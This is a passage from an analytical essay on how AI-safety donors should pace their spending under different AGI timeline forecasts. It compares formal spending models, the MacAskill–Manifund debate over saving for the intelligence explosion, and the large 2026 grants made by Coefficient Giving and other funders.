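This effect depends on the model. Dickens's 2026 rule splits the budget among possible arrival dates, and its first-year rate is the average of 1 divided by the wait. Early dates dominate that average, so a wider curve raises the rate. The results differ because Dickens's donor has committed each part of the budget to a date, so after a year without AGI, the money meant for an early date is gone. The funder in the formula has one pool of money and chooses the single schedule that does best on average.

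The late percentiles matter more here than a donor planning next year's budget might expect. Epoch AI collected the chances that the older forecasts gave for 2030, 2050 and 2100, filling in some by interpolation, and these make it possible to test the fitted curves:

- For the 2022 researcher survey, Epoch has 12%, 40% and 74%. The fitted curve gives 12%, 42% and 72%, which is good enough.
- For biological anchors, Epoch has 78% by 2100 and the fitted curve has 87%. Following the published figures for 2030, 2036, 2050 and 2100 instead of a lognormal lowers the 2020 rate from 1.8% to about 1.5%.
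- For Cotra's update, the curve gives 71% by 2050, but she said 60%. Keeping her own figures, with Epoch's 97% for 2100, lowers the rate from 3.9% to 3.4%.

Different early dates can move the biological-anchors rate in the opposite direction. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave the report's median as about 2050. A curve through that median and the 15% chance by 2036 gives a rate of 2.2%. All of these readings of the 2020 report are within half a point of 2%, and none is close to the current Metaculus rate.

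The expert panel's forecast is more sensitive because its published dates are conditional on agreement before 2100 that AGI exists. The formula gives 1.9% with linear interpolation between the panel's dates and the 20% chance of no agreement treated as AGI arriving after 2100 or never. A donor who ignored the condition would get 3.0% and spend over 50% more.

### What the year 2100 does to the late forecasts

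The assumption that all the money is gone by 2100 matters because without an end date the formula gives a rate of zero for every lognormal forecast. Once the declining hazard falls below *ηr*, which is 1.5% a year here, an extra year of investment returns outweighs the risk of waiting. From then on the integrand rises, so the integral is infinite.

On the curve for the 2022 researcher survey, this happens around 2070. A funder following that curve would set aside 61% of today's capital for the years after 2050, and a large part of that for the last three decades of the century. Moving the end date to 2150 nearly halves the survey's first-year rate, from 1.5% to 0.8%. The Metaculus rates fall proportionally less, from 3.0% to 2.3% for the 2022 forecast and from 13% to 11% for the current one.

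Even a forecaster in 2022 who was certain that AGI would never arrive would also get a rate of 0.5%, solely because the funder has to finish spending within 78 years. About a third of the 1.5% for the researcher survey therefore comes from that deadline.

A discount rate is a better way to limit the horizon than an arbitrary year. A rate of 2% a year exceeds the 1.5% threshold, so the area stays finite even if the hazard drops to zero. Moving the end date to 2150 then changes the survey's rate only from 3.5% to 3.2%. But the result now depends on the choice of 2%, as it previously did on the choice of 2100, and adding the discount more than doubles the survey's rate. For a donor who believes the researcher survey, the yearly risk of other catastrophes is about as important an input as the date of AGI, and far less studied. The rates of 1.5% to 2.2% in the table are best read as "low", without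 much weight on the decimals.

This affects even the current Metaculus forecast. With a median four years away, the funder still reserves about a quarter of the money for after 2050, because a σ of 1.5 leaves a 12% chance that AGI will not have arrived by then. Because of that tail, the discount rate raises the figure from 13% to 18%. Most donors who accept a 2030 median probably don't think they are saving for the 2060s, and 13% is too low for those who have no plans to.

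### Why the published rates are higher

Applying the formula to Cook and Corlouer's arrival curves removes the forecast as a source of disagreement. For median AGI arrival dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, the formula gives average rates from 2022 to 2030 of about 16%, 3.4% and 2.4%. The published averages for a problem of medium difficulty are 30%, 12% and 10%. Both sets of rates fall as AGI gets further away, but the published rates are two to four times as high and fall less steeply.

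Neither the end date nor the growth of capital can explain the gap between 3% and 12%. The published model also stops at 2100, and putting its faster growth into the formula halves the first-year rate for the 2040 median, from 3.2% to 1.6%, because money left invested earns more. Adding the 2% discount rate raises the figure to 3.6%, so the two inputs roughly cancel and most of the gap remains.

Decay is a reason to buy research and influence late, so it doesn't favor early spending either. Only two remaining features do, and one of them is the rising price of influence.

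The other factor, probably the larger one, is the S-shaped success curve. With a straight line, a unit of research adds the same amount to the chance of success whether it is bought in 2022 or 2045. On the S-curve, each unit adds less once the funder has passed the 50% point, so money kept for later is worth less. This fits the published results for a 2050 median, where the funder with the hard problem, who never gets far up the curve, comes closest to the formula's 2.4%.

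The straight-line formula cannot reproduce any effect of difficulty, including the reversal at a 2030 median, where the hard problem has the highest published spending rate. It is a fair guide to how much a change of forecast matters, but a donor who believes success has a threshold should expect the right spending rate to be higher than the formula gives.

The 2021 model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives rates much closer to the formula's. Dickens's example of the lognormal implies a σ of 1.4. If the model's runs used the same σ, the formula gives 4.9% for a median ten years away, compared with Dickens's 5%. For a median of 2050, the formula gives 1.8% at the start, while Dickens's published rate peaks at 3% some decades later. The agreement is partly coincidental, because Dickens's donor holds back since leftover money has value after AGI, while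 the formula's funder holds back since AGI may be far off.

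## What it costs to plan on the wrong forecast

Under the straight-line formula, a donor who trusts Metaculus in late 2026 would spend at more than five times the rate of one who trusts the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The gap matters only if following the wrong schedule does much harm. Cook estimated that harm in December 2022 by finding the best schedule for each of two forecasts, then scoring each schedule as if the other forecast were right.

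The "short" forecast has a median of 2027, and the "medium" one, labelled Metaculus, has a median of 2039. A funder who isn't sure which to believe can mix them by taking a weighted average of their probabilities for each year. Cook lists the quartiles of several mixes.

| Weight on the short forecast | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
| 75% | 2025 | 2028 | 2034 |
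| 50% | 2026 | 2030 | 2041 |
| 25% | 2027 | 2033 | 2051 |
| 0% | 2030 | 2039 | 2060 |

The median of the even mix is 2030, three years earlier than the midpoint between 2027 and 2039. The short forecast concentrates its probability in a few years, so it accounts for most of the mix's probability in the early years, and the medium forecast accounts for nearly all of it in the later years.

### Spending too fast and spending too slowly

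The scores below are discounted chances of success for a problem of medium difficulty. They can be compared only within a column, because the two forecasts differ in how much time they leave for research and how much discounting lowers the score.

| Model | Schedule followed | Short forecast is right | Medium forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and influence | Best for short | 21.3% | 12.7% |
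| Research and influence | Best for medium | 17.8% | 17.2% |
| Alternate (capacity) | Best for short | 13.4% | 14.8% |
| Alternate (capacity) | Best for medium | 11.3% | 21.7% |

If the short forecast is right, a funder who was certain of the medium one makes a relative gain of 20% by switching schedules (from 17.8% to 21.3%). If the medium forecast is right, a funder who was certain of the short one gains 35%. In the alternate model, which tracks the funder's capacity, Cook gives the gains as 18% and 45%.

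Cook's summary almost certainly swaps these two gains. It attributes a gain of about 40% to moving from medium to short timelines, and 20% to the reverse, but the scores show the opposite. Cook also reads the charts as showing that the largest gains go to people who are very confident in short timelines but wrong. So in this model, spending too fast is a worse mistake than spending too slowly.

The percentages make the difference between the two mistakes look larger than it is. In the research-and-influence model, spending too fast lowers the chance of success by 4.5 percentage points, and spending too slowly lowers it by 3.5. The percentages also depend on the baseline, which includes some chance of success without any spending. If that part were five points in every case, subtracting it would raise the gains from correcting the mistakes from 35% and 20% to 58% and 27%. Cook drew a separate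 set of charts with that part removed.

Overspending is worst when the problem is hard. A funder who expects AGI by 2027 will probably empty the fund before it has grown large enough to reach the steep part of the success curve. Cook found that correcting a mistake helps least when the problem is easy, probably because the funder does well on almost any spending schedule.

All these figures assume the funder never notices the mistake. A funder who planned for 2027 would cut spending once the late 2020s passed without AGI, though much of the money would be gone by then. A funder who planned for 2039 could spend faster if AI began to improve faster than expected. Both errors should therefore cost somewhat less in practice.

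### Why small changes of mind matter so little

Few people move from certainty in one forecast to certainty in the other. Cook found little or no gain from revising the spending plan when a funder's credence in the short forecast changes by less than ten percentage points, and very little even when it rises from 40% to 60%.

The scores in the table explain why. The model averages success over arrival dates, so a schedule's score under a mix is the weighted average of its scores under the two forecasts:

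score under the mix = *p* × (score if short is right) + (1 − *p*) × (score if medium is right)

where *p* is the weight on the short forecast. At an even split, the medium schedule scores 17.5% and the short schedule 17.0%. No schedule can do better than the best score in each column, and those two average 19.25%. A funder with an even split who simply follows the medium schedule is therefore at most 1.75 points below the best possible plan.

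The same arithmetic limits the value of a small update. Moving ten points of weight from the medium forecast to the short one raises the short schedule's score by 0.86 points and the medium schedule's by 0.06. The scores of the best schedules for intermediate mixes of the two forecasts rise by amounts between these, so changing schedule after a ten-point update gains at most 0.8 points.

The actual gain is probably much smaller. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) shows that when the best choice changes smoothly with a person's beliefs, the value of new information grows roughly with the square of the change in belief. A small update would change the plan only slightly, and the old plan was already close to the best one. In Cook's main model, a complete reversal in belief is worth about 4 points on average, so by this rule a 50-point update would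 be worth about 1 point and a 10-point update about 0.04.

De Lara and Gossner also describe an exception, where someone is torn between two very different actions. Even a little information can then settle the choice, and its value grows in proportion to the change in belief. Cook's main model may come close to this in places. Its charts contain blocks with straight edges, which Cook attributes to small increases in credence pushing strongly towards early spending. A funder at such an edge might change the budget a lot after a small update, but the two budgets would be almost equally good there, so choosing the wrong one would do little harm.

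This also gives a rough value for research on timelines. Nobody knows beforehand what the research will find, so its value is an average over the possible results. Cook's example is a person with 60% credence in the short forecast, who has a one-in-four chance each of ending at 20% or staying at 60%, and an even chance of ending at 80%. With the square rule, that research is worth about a quarter of a percentage point in the chance of success. In one set of runs published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, adding 10% to the $4 billion of starting capital raised the discounted chance of success by 1.5 points. At that rate, a quarter of a point is worth about $60 million. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the two sets of runs use different assumptions about difficulty, but it suggests that a large funder could reasonably pay for better forecasts even if they would barely change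 its chance of success.

For individuals, the main loss is time. Cook sketched a toy model, warning that it is "highly flawed", in which a person stops working to think about timelines and is more productive afterward. If better timelines raise yearly output by 20% and 12 years are left, the person produces more overall only if the thinking takes less than two years.

### Averaging several forecasts

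Many donors don't choose one forecast. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts is a reason to hold a wide distribution, and suggests that mixing the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil is a reasonable option. All three had forecast the same event, AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs. A mix of forecasts about different events is harder to interpret, because part of its width comes from differences in definition.

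If a donor averages the dates in Cook's two forecasts instead of the probabilities, the median moves from 2030 to 2033. On lognormal curves through Cook's quartiles, the chance of AGI by 2027 falls from about 32% to 22%. According to *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, the two methods always give the same mean, but averaging dates gives a lower variance.

A third method averages the logarithms of the odds. If one expert gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%, this method yields about 3.2%, while a plain average of the probabilities yields 5.5%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the plain average for someone who would trust the experts but doesn't know which one to trust. Others defend the log-odds method, partly because it has performed better in some simulations.

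The plain average has a more direct justification in a spending model. If a donor thinks one of two forecasts is right but can't tell which, the weighted score in the formula above applies exactly. Averaging dates suits a donor who regards the forecasts as imprecise measurements of the same quantity, which is how Roodman wanted to treat the biological anchors.

After averaging the probabilities, the donor should compute one spending schedule from the mix. Averaging the spending rates instead gives a different, usually higher answer. Nobody seems to have published this calculation for the 2026 forecasts, but the straight-line formula gives a rough estimate if the donor treats Metaculus and the expert panel as forecasting the same deadline. The first-year rate is 13% under the Metaculus forecast and 2.2% under the panel's. Those average about 7.5%, but the rate for an even mix of the two forecasts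 is only 4.2%. It is that low because there is an even chance that the panel is right, in which case the money may have to last for decades.

The formula also shows how much each mistake would reduce the research the donor can expect to buy before AGI arrives.

| Schedule followed | Loss if Metaculus is right | Loss if the panel is right |
|---|---|---|
| Best for Metaculus | none | 6% |
| Best for the panel | 7% | none |
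| Best for an even mix | 4% | under 1% |

These losses are small for a fivefold difference in spending rates. With a returns exponent of 0.3, one fifth of the annual budget still buys 62% as much research that year, and the donor can spend the rest later. The losses are smaller than Cook's partly because the formula leaves out the S-shaped success curve. If success depends on reaching a threshold in time, a 7% shortfall in research could reduce the chance of success by much more than 7%.

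### Which way to lean

A donor who has to choose between Cook's two schedules, and cannot use one designed for a mix, should prefer the short schedule only if their credence in the short forecast is above 56%, according to the scores from the research-and-influence model. In the alternate model, the threshold is 77%. A donor whose credence rises from 10% to 50% would have no reason to switch under either model.

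Those thresholds assume that, apart from the discount rate, success is equally valuable whenever AGI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions this, estimating that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if companies fully automate AI research by 2035 than if they do so by 2027, mainly because a very early arrival makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. If that increase applied to every case under the medium forecast, the 56% threshold would rise to between 63% and 66%. But half of the medium forecast lies after 2039, and Forethought rates a future with full automation in 2045 as less valuable than one with it in 2027, because authoritarian countries would probably have more influence by then, so the threshold might hardly change. These estimates come from a rough research note and are judgements about politics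 more than about spending.

Forethought also argues that with only a year or two left, funders would struggle to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars, since new organizations need time to hire and train people. It concludes that researchers who can start work immediately may do the most good by planning for short timelines, while funders have more influence if timelines are medium.

Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society put somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk go further and bet on it. To show what such a bet can lose, he gives the example of a book that takes five years to have an effect. On his forecast, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. A funder who rejected every such project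 would give up a lot of value to avoid a fairly small loss.

Cook was less confident in these results than in the earlier spending rates, and expected smaller gains in the version of the model that treats nearly all the inputs as uncertain. Cook's "short" and "medium" labels are also dated. The Metaculus median for the first general AI system is now 15 April 2030, less than three and a half years away, down from November 2030 in late October. Cook's short forecast had a median wait of four to five years, so a donor who follows Metaculus today has a short forecast in Cook's terms, while the expert panel's median of 2050 is closer to Cook's medium forecast.

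In 2022, funders were spending well below the rate that the model recommended even for a 2040 median, so Cook concluded that a modest push for faster spending made sense whatever someone thought of short timelines. Extra money achieves more when everyone else is spending too little, so Cook also thought the published 20% probably understated the gain for a donor who moves from medium to short timelines. Choosing between medium and short timelines would become urgent only once the field was spending at about the rate that medium timelines support.

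## Why donors who share short timelines still disagree about spending

A timeline forecast is only one input to a spending model. In the summer of 2026, people who all thought very powerful AI could arrive within a few years gave large donors opposite advice.

In a conversation with Tom Davidson that Forethought released in July, William MacAskill argued that large donors should invest now and give most of their money away during the *intelligence explosion*, the period when AI does most AI research and progress becomes very fast. Manifund, a nonprofit that runs an online platform for charitable grants, replied in August with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. Manifund had seen a draft in which MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of the current budget before the end of 2029, and thought the figure should be 30–50%. The draft was still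 not on Forethought's *William MacAskill* page in late November, so the 5% is known only from Manifund's description.

Ignoring investment growth, 5% spread over the three and a half years to the end of 2029 works out to about 1.5% a year, and Manifund's range to 10–18% a year.

### The two cases

MacAskill expects a donor who takes transformative AI seriously to earn extraordinary returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original investment, because markets don't seem to have priced in what AI will do. He also thinks money will be easier to use well later. Charities grow slowly today because they can't hire enough good people, and AI that can fully replace human workers would remove that limit. A donor could then pay for AI systems to research neglected problems, such as defenses against engineered pathogens, or to work in fields that need little beyond thinking, such as population ethics.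 When intellectual work becomes cheap, other prices will shift too, and MacAskill expects a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for donors who adapt faster than large institutions.

None of this works if donors must spend all their money by the time AGI arrives. MacAskill rejects that deadline, but the spending models all assume it in some form.

Manifund accepts that AI investments could do very well but points out that most future donors to the same causes already hold them. Those donors' wealth will grow as fast as the patient donor's, so the patient donor's share of all giving won't rise. MacAskill wants to spend once a donor can hand a foundation over to "some aligned AI", but Manifund objects that people may have little influence left by then, and that giving AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment looks like letting it take over. Manifund would rather spend while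 humans still hold some power, using the AI that already exists. It also argues that new organizations need years to work out what to do and to earn trust, and that donors need practice at giving away large sums.

Neither side has published a model behind its percentage. Dickens's budget-splitting rule of May 2026 appears to be the only spending model from 2025 or 2026 that starts from an AI timeline. It gives a first-year spending rate of about 20% for a seven-year median, and would give about 47% for a three-year median. The rule omits investment returns, so it can't be used to test MacAskill's argument, but the straight-line formula can.

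### What a very high return does to the formula

With a constant hazard *h*, the best spending rate is (*h* − *ηr*) / (1 − η). The table uses η = 0.3 and compares a hazard of 10% a year, which puts the median about seven years away, with one of 23%, which puts it three years away. Returns compound continuously, so a 50% return in the table means money grows by 65% in a year.

| Investment return | Best spending rate, median seven years away | Best spending rate, median three years away |
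|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 31% |
| 10% | 10% | 29% |
| 20% | 6% | 24% |
| 30% | 1% | 20% |
| 50% | no sensible answer | 11% |

With the seven-year median and a 50% return, the formula gives −7%, which means that no best schedule exists, not that the donor should borrow. Delaying all spending by another year always improves the plan, so a donor who followed that reasoning would never spend anything. The formula reaches zero when the return equals *h*/η, which is 33% a year for the seven-year median and 77% for the three-year one.

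Both of those returns would multiply the donor's money about tenfold by the median date. By then there is an even chance that AGI has arrived and the money is useless. If it hasn't arrived, the donor has ten times as much money, which buys twice as much research (10^0.3 ≈ 2), so the doubled output and the halved chance cancel. The growth at which the formula stops working depends on the returns exponent η, not on the length of the wait. It is fourfold at η = 0.5 and 32-fold at η = 0.2. At Cook's estimate of η it is about tenfold, which is the bottom of MacAskill's range of 10 to 100 times.

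No fund can grow that fast for long. One that grew tenfold every three years would be ten billion times as large after thirty. If the return instead drops to 5% after 2029, the formula works again, and for the three-year median it gives:

- with tenfold growth by the end of 2029, a first-year rate of 16%, and 48% of today's capital set aside for spending in the first three years;
- with hundredfold growth, a first-year rate of 7%, and 37% set aside for those years.

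Both shares fall within Manifund's range. If money becomes useless when AGI arrives, even a hundredfold return leaves the figure far from 5%.

The return is also in doubt. A reader of the reply remarked that if such gains were easy to get without much risk, everyone in a position to follow MacAskill's advice should start a competitor to Jane Street, a highly profitable trading firm. Anthropic's size is another reason for doubt. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that the company listed in November at a value of $1.5 trillion. A hundredfold rise from there would make it worth $150 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year. That isn't impossible if AI comes to do most of the world's work, but a donor whose wealth is already in Anthropic shares should probably plan on a return closer to the low end of MacAskill's range.

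The formula also treats the return and the arrival date as unrelated, but AI shares would probably rise most in scenarios where AI improves fastest. Many of the largest gains would then come too late for a donor who thinks money is useless after AGI, but at the time when MacAskill wants to spend them.

### What each side has to believe about later money

Since the return can't account for the gap by itself, most of it must come from what money can do once the intelligence explosion has begun. A calculation with only two periods shows how much. Suppose a donor spends a share *A* of today's capital before 2030 and invests the rest, which grows *G*-fold and pays for work during the explosion. With η = 0.3, the total achieved is

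*A*^0.3 + *w* × (*G* × (1 − *A*))^0.3

Here *w* is how much a given sum achieves in the later period compared with now, averaged over the chance that it achieves nothing. The best share to spend early is

*A* = 1 / (1 + (*w* × *G*^0.3)^(1/0.7))

| What a given sum achieves later, compared with now (*w*) | Money grows 5% a year | Money grows tenfold | Money grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 72% | 50% | 27% |
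| The same | 48% | 27% | 12% |
| Twice as much | 26% | 12% | 5% |
| Four times as much | 11% | 5% | 2% |

A donor arrives at 5% only by expecting a given sum to achieve four times as much during the explosion as it would now if money grows tenfold, or twice as much if it grows a hundredfold. Manifund's 30–50% follows from tenfold growth if the same sum achieves between half and nine tenths as much later. Two donors who agree on the date and on tenfold growth can therefore arrive at 5% and 50%, because one expects a given sum to achieve four times as much later and the other expects it to achieve half as much.

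A factor of four is hard to reach because it already includes the cases where the money fails. If a donor sees an even chance that by then either humans have lost control or governments have seized the fund, each sum must work eight times as well in the remaining cases. AI labor might make that possible, but with η = 0.3 the price of research would have to fall about a thousandfold, for example from $200,000 to $200 for a year of a skilled researcher's work. At that price everyone else could buy research too, including AI companies, and the most useful projects might no longer need a donor.

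The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz holds roughly this view. A commenter on the forum version of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* quotes him as calling MacAskill's position "bonkers". Mowshowitz argues that the moment of greatest leverage will have passed by the time the invested money is ready, because either people will be dead or have already lost, or things will be going well and funding will be abundant. His argument leaves out the possibility that humanity survives and the outcome is still open, which MacAskill's case can rest on. MacAskill and Davidson discuss a future in which only a small elite can get superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice, and how to avoid it. A donor who thinks the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value has a reason to save money for that stage, even if doing so somewhat lowers the chance that humanity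 survives.

A modeller might prefer to represent AI labor by a higher returns exponent, η, in the later period, since MacAskill predicts that large budgets will stop being wasteful. Comparing two exponents makes the answer depend on the unit of money, the error Trammell found in the 2022 model's fire alarm. Choosing a budget that achieves the same in both periods avoids this. If that budget is the field's current one and η rises from 0.3 to 0.6, ten times the budget achieves four times as much instead of twice as much. The 2022 model can't represent such a change because its exponents are constant.

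MacAskill and Davidson also discuss value drift, the risk that a donor who saves for years ends up caring about other things. Adding Dickens's rate of value drift for old foundations, 0.5% a year, to the discount rate would barely matter over three years, but that rate is weak evidence about people in their thirties who have just become billionaires. As one remedy, MacAskill and Davidson consider having donors irrevocably give the money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution.

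### Whether organizations can wait

Every version of the formula assumes that money turns into research instantly. Manifund argues that this is false because organizations have to be built first. If this is right, early spending increases what later money can achieve, and the two are no longer competing uses of the same budget. A donor might then spend half the money before 2030 largely to build organizations that can use the other half.

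MacAskill agrees with part of this. Manifund quotes him dividing philanthropy into funding what a donor would have funded anyway, investing to give more in the coming years, and spending now to give more, and more effectively, at the crucial time. He says the last "will often actually look the best." Manifund replies that ordinary grants and preparatory grants are much the same, since a charity that receives an ordinary grant this year learns how to use a larger one. Some of the gap between 5% and 30–50% may therefore exist because the two sides differ in how much existing grantmaking they count as preparation.

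Forethought's summary of the episode also mentions a worry of MacAskill's that could undo his whole argument. Giving well at a large scale might require one real-world trial after another, a process that no amount of AI labor could speed up. Manifund raises nearly the same objection. If this is right, *w* falls to 1 or below for a donor who arrives in 2030 with a great deal of money and no experience, and the best share to spend early, assuming tenfold growth, rises from 5% to at least 27%.

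The two also disagree about how much good money could do today. MacAskill estimated that the opportunities worth funding now total "maybe on the order of like hundreds of millions per year." Manifund thought donors could find far more, for example in elections. It expected $20 billion of spending on the 2026 American elections and more in 2028, when voters may choose the government that will be in office during the intelligence explosion. Campaigns can spend large sums, but that doesn't show that an extra dollar changes who wins. Manifund also has a stake in the answer, because it proposed giving $100 million to its own grantmaking program.

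### When other donors get rich too

In Manifund's example, a donor can give $1 billion this year and provide half of all funding, or wait until the money has grown to $10 billion. By then, the $100 billion a year that other donors are preparing to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, so the donor's $10 billion will be 1% of the total. If impact is proportional to a donor's share of all funding, giving now does fifty times as much good as waiting.

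That rule is too extreme, because it implies that a trillion dollars achieves no more in total than two billion. With η = 0.3 applied to everyone's combined spending, giving now does about ten times as much good. This still reverses the result for a sole funder, for whom the same tenfold growth doubles what the money achieves. The 2022 model can't show this effect because, as Trammell complained, it has only one funder.

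Other donors' wealth affects the value of a small donor's dollar only once they spend it. Suppose the small donor's investments grow tenfold by 2030, and a given amount of total spending in the field buys as much then as it does now. The value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to that total raised to the power 0.7, so the total would have to rise 27-fold to cancel the tenfold return. It would have to go from the roughly $1.6 billion that AI safety nonprofits will receive in 2026 to about $43 billion a year. Spending has been growing about 1.6-fold a year, and three more years at that pace would raise it fourfold, so the donor would get much more value by waiting.

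Giving could rise much faster because donors have promised so much money. Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of philanthropic assets. Spending 10% of that a year would mean $37 billion in annual giving across all causes. Anthropic's seven co-founders alone have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price according to Pollard.

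If AI shares rise tenfold, Ransohoff's $370 billion becomes $3.7 trillion. If the owners then give away 10% a year, they will give $370 billion, and a small donor gains nothing by waiting if just 12% of that giving goes to AI safety. But in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the political theorist Rob Reich notes that in earlier waves of new wealth even the rich gave away only about 1% or 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, more than three quarters of the giving would have to go to AI safety, and at 1% even all of it would fall short. Manifund's argument therefore also depends on how fast the newly rich give, which can't be read from an AGI forecast.

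The same reasoning had already persuaded some smaller donors to give sooner. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) considers a charity that expects $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could split it evenly between the two years or give it all now. Giving it all now moves $100,000 from next year, when it would add 1% to the charity's funding, to this year, when it would add 9%. With η = 0.3, a dollar given this year does about five times as much good as one given next year, so the donor would need a fivefold return within twelve months to justify waiting. The author conceded that Anthropic might fail, that it might take years to go public, or that its employees might prefer other causes.

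MacAskill thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. If the largest funders follow his advice to hold back, money will be scarcer now than later, which strengthens the case for everyone else to give early. Trammell's models of funders who differ in patience produce the same division between those who wait and those who give early.

### What funders are doing in 2026

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, has sided with Manifund. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, as much as in all of 2025. Across all causes, it was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient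 Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

Coefficient gives two main reasons for increasing its spending. First, many experts and the head of its AI safety grantmaking now expect transformative AI sooner, potentially within a few years. In the models, this corresponds to a higher hazard. Second, Coefficient expects a wave of new donors and wants organizations to be ready for their money. It thinks funding today is worth more than funding in two years because organizations need time to hire and plan. A model with one funder and instant research cannot represent this second reason, which might justify much of the increase on its own. Coefficient also believes that most of its grants are worth making even if transformative AI takes much longer.

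Preparation and ordinary funding overlap in Coefficient's recent grants. It approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. More than $70 million will let Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, expand over two years, and $68 million will help Epoch AI roughly triple its capacity over three. Because such grants cover several years, the $1 billion of commitments overstates what grantees will spend in 2026. Even so, the total suggests that "hundreds of millions per year" underestimated what a donor could find to fund, unless Coefficient has lowered its standards. Coefficient says it still turns down many good proposals.

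Even this spending is slow relative to the money that may eventually arrive. Rough estimates put the capital donors will one day make available for AI safety at more than $100 billion in today's terms, so $1.6 billion is at most 1.6% of it, close to MacAskill's figure expressed as a yearly rate. If spending keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, the field will spend about $13 billion from 2027 to 2029. At a 5% return, a fund would need about $12 billion today to pay for that, or 12% of $100 billion, which is between the two camps' figures. If investments double every year, the fund would need only $3 billion, or 3%. A donor can therefore raise spending quickly and still roughly follow MacAskill's advice, provided investments return as much as expected.

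Many of the new donors have to wait. Pollard reports that a large share of Anthropic's employees can't sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027. The models don't include this restriction and let a funder spend any part of its capital at any time. How the donors will spend after that date is uncertain. In the Asterisk discussion, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called Ransohoff's spending rate of 10% a year "not a crazy assumption", because these donors may spend faster than earlier ones did, but he warned that both the rate and the size of the fortunes could be very different.

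Reich worried that advisers would steer the new money into donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for giving the money to charity. Berger was less concerned and thought such funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich answered that some accounts sit untouched for decades, which an average doesn't show. Private foundations, the other common vehicle, have to pay out only 5% a year. A donor who puts money into a donor-advised fund without a plan could end up with MacAskill's spending rate, about 1.5% a year, without accepting any of his arguments.

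Reich also drew the opposite conclusion to MacAskill's about what a belief in AGI implies. He argued that if AGI brings abundance within ten or twenty years, fewer causes will need charity afterward, so people who expect this should give much faster than philanthropists usually do. He thought the newly rich at Anthropic would do so if they had "the courage of their convictions."

Coefficient says that staff time is the main limit on its impact. MacAskill expects AI to end that shortage. For now, the foundation is hiring aggressively and has shortened its approval process so much that a $10 million grant for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety took 12 days from the first conversation.
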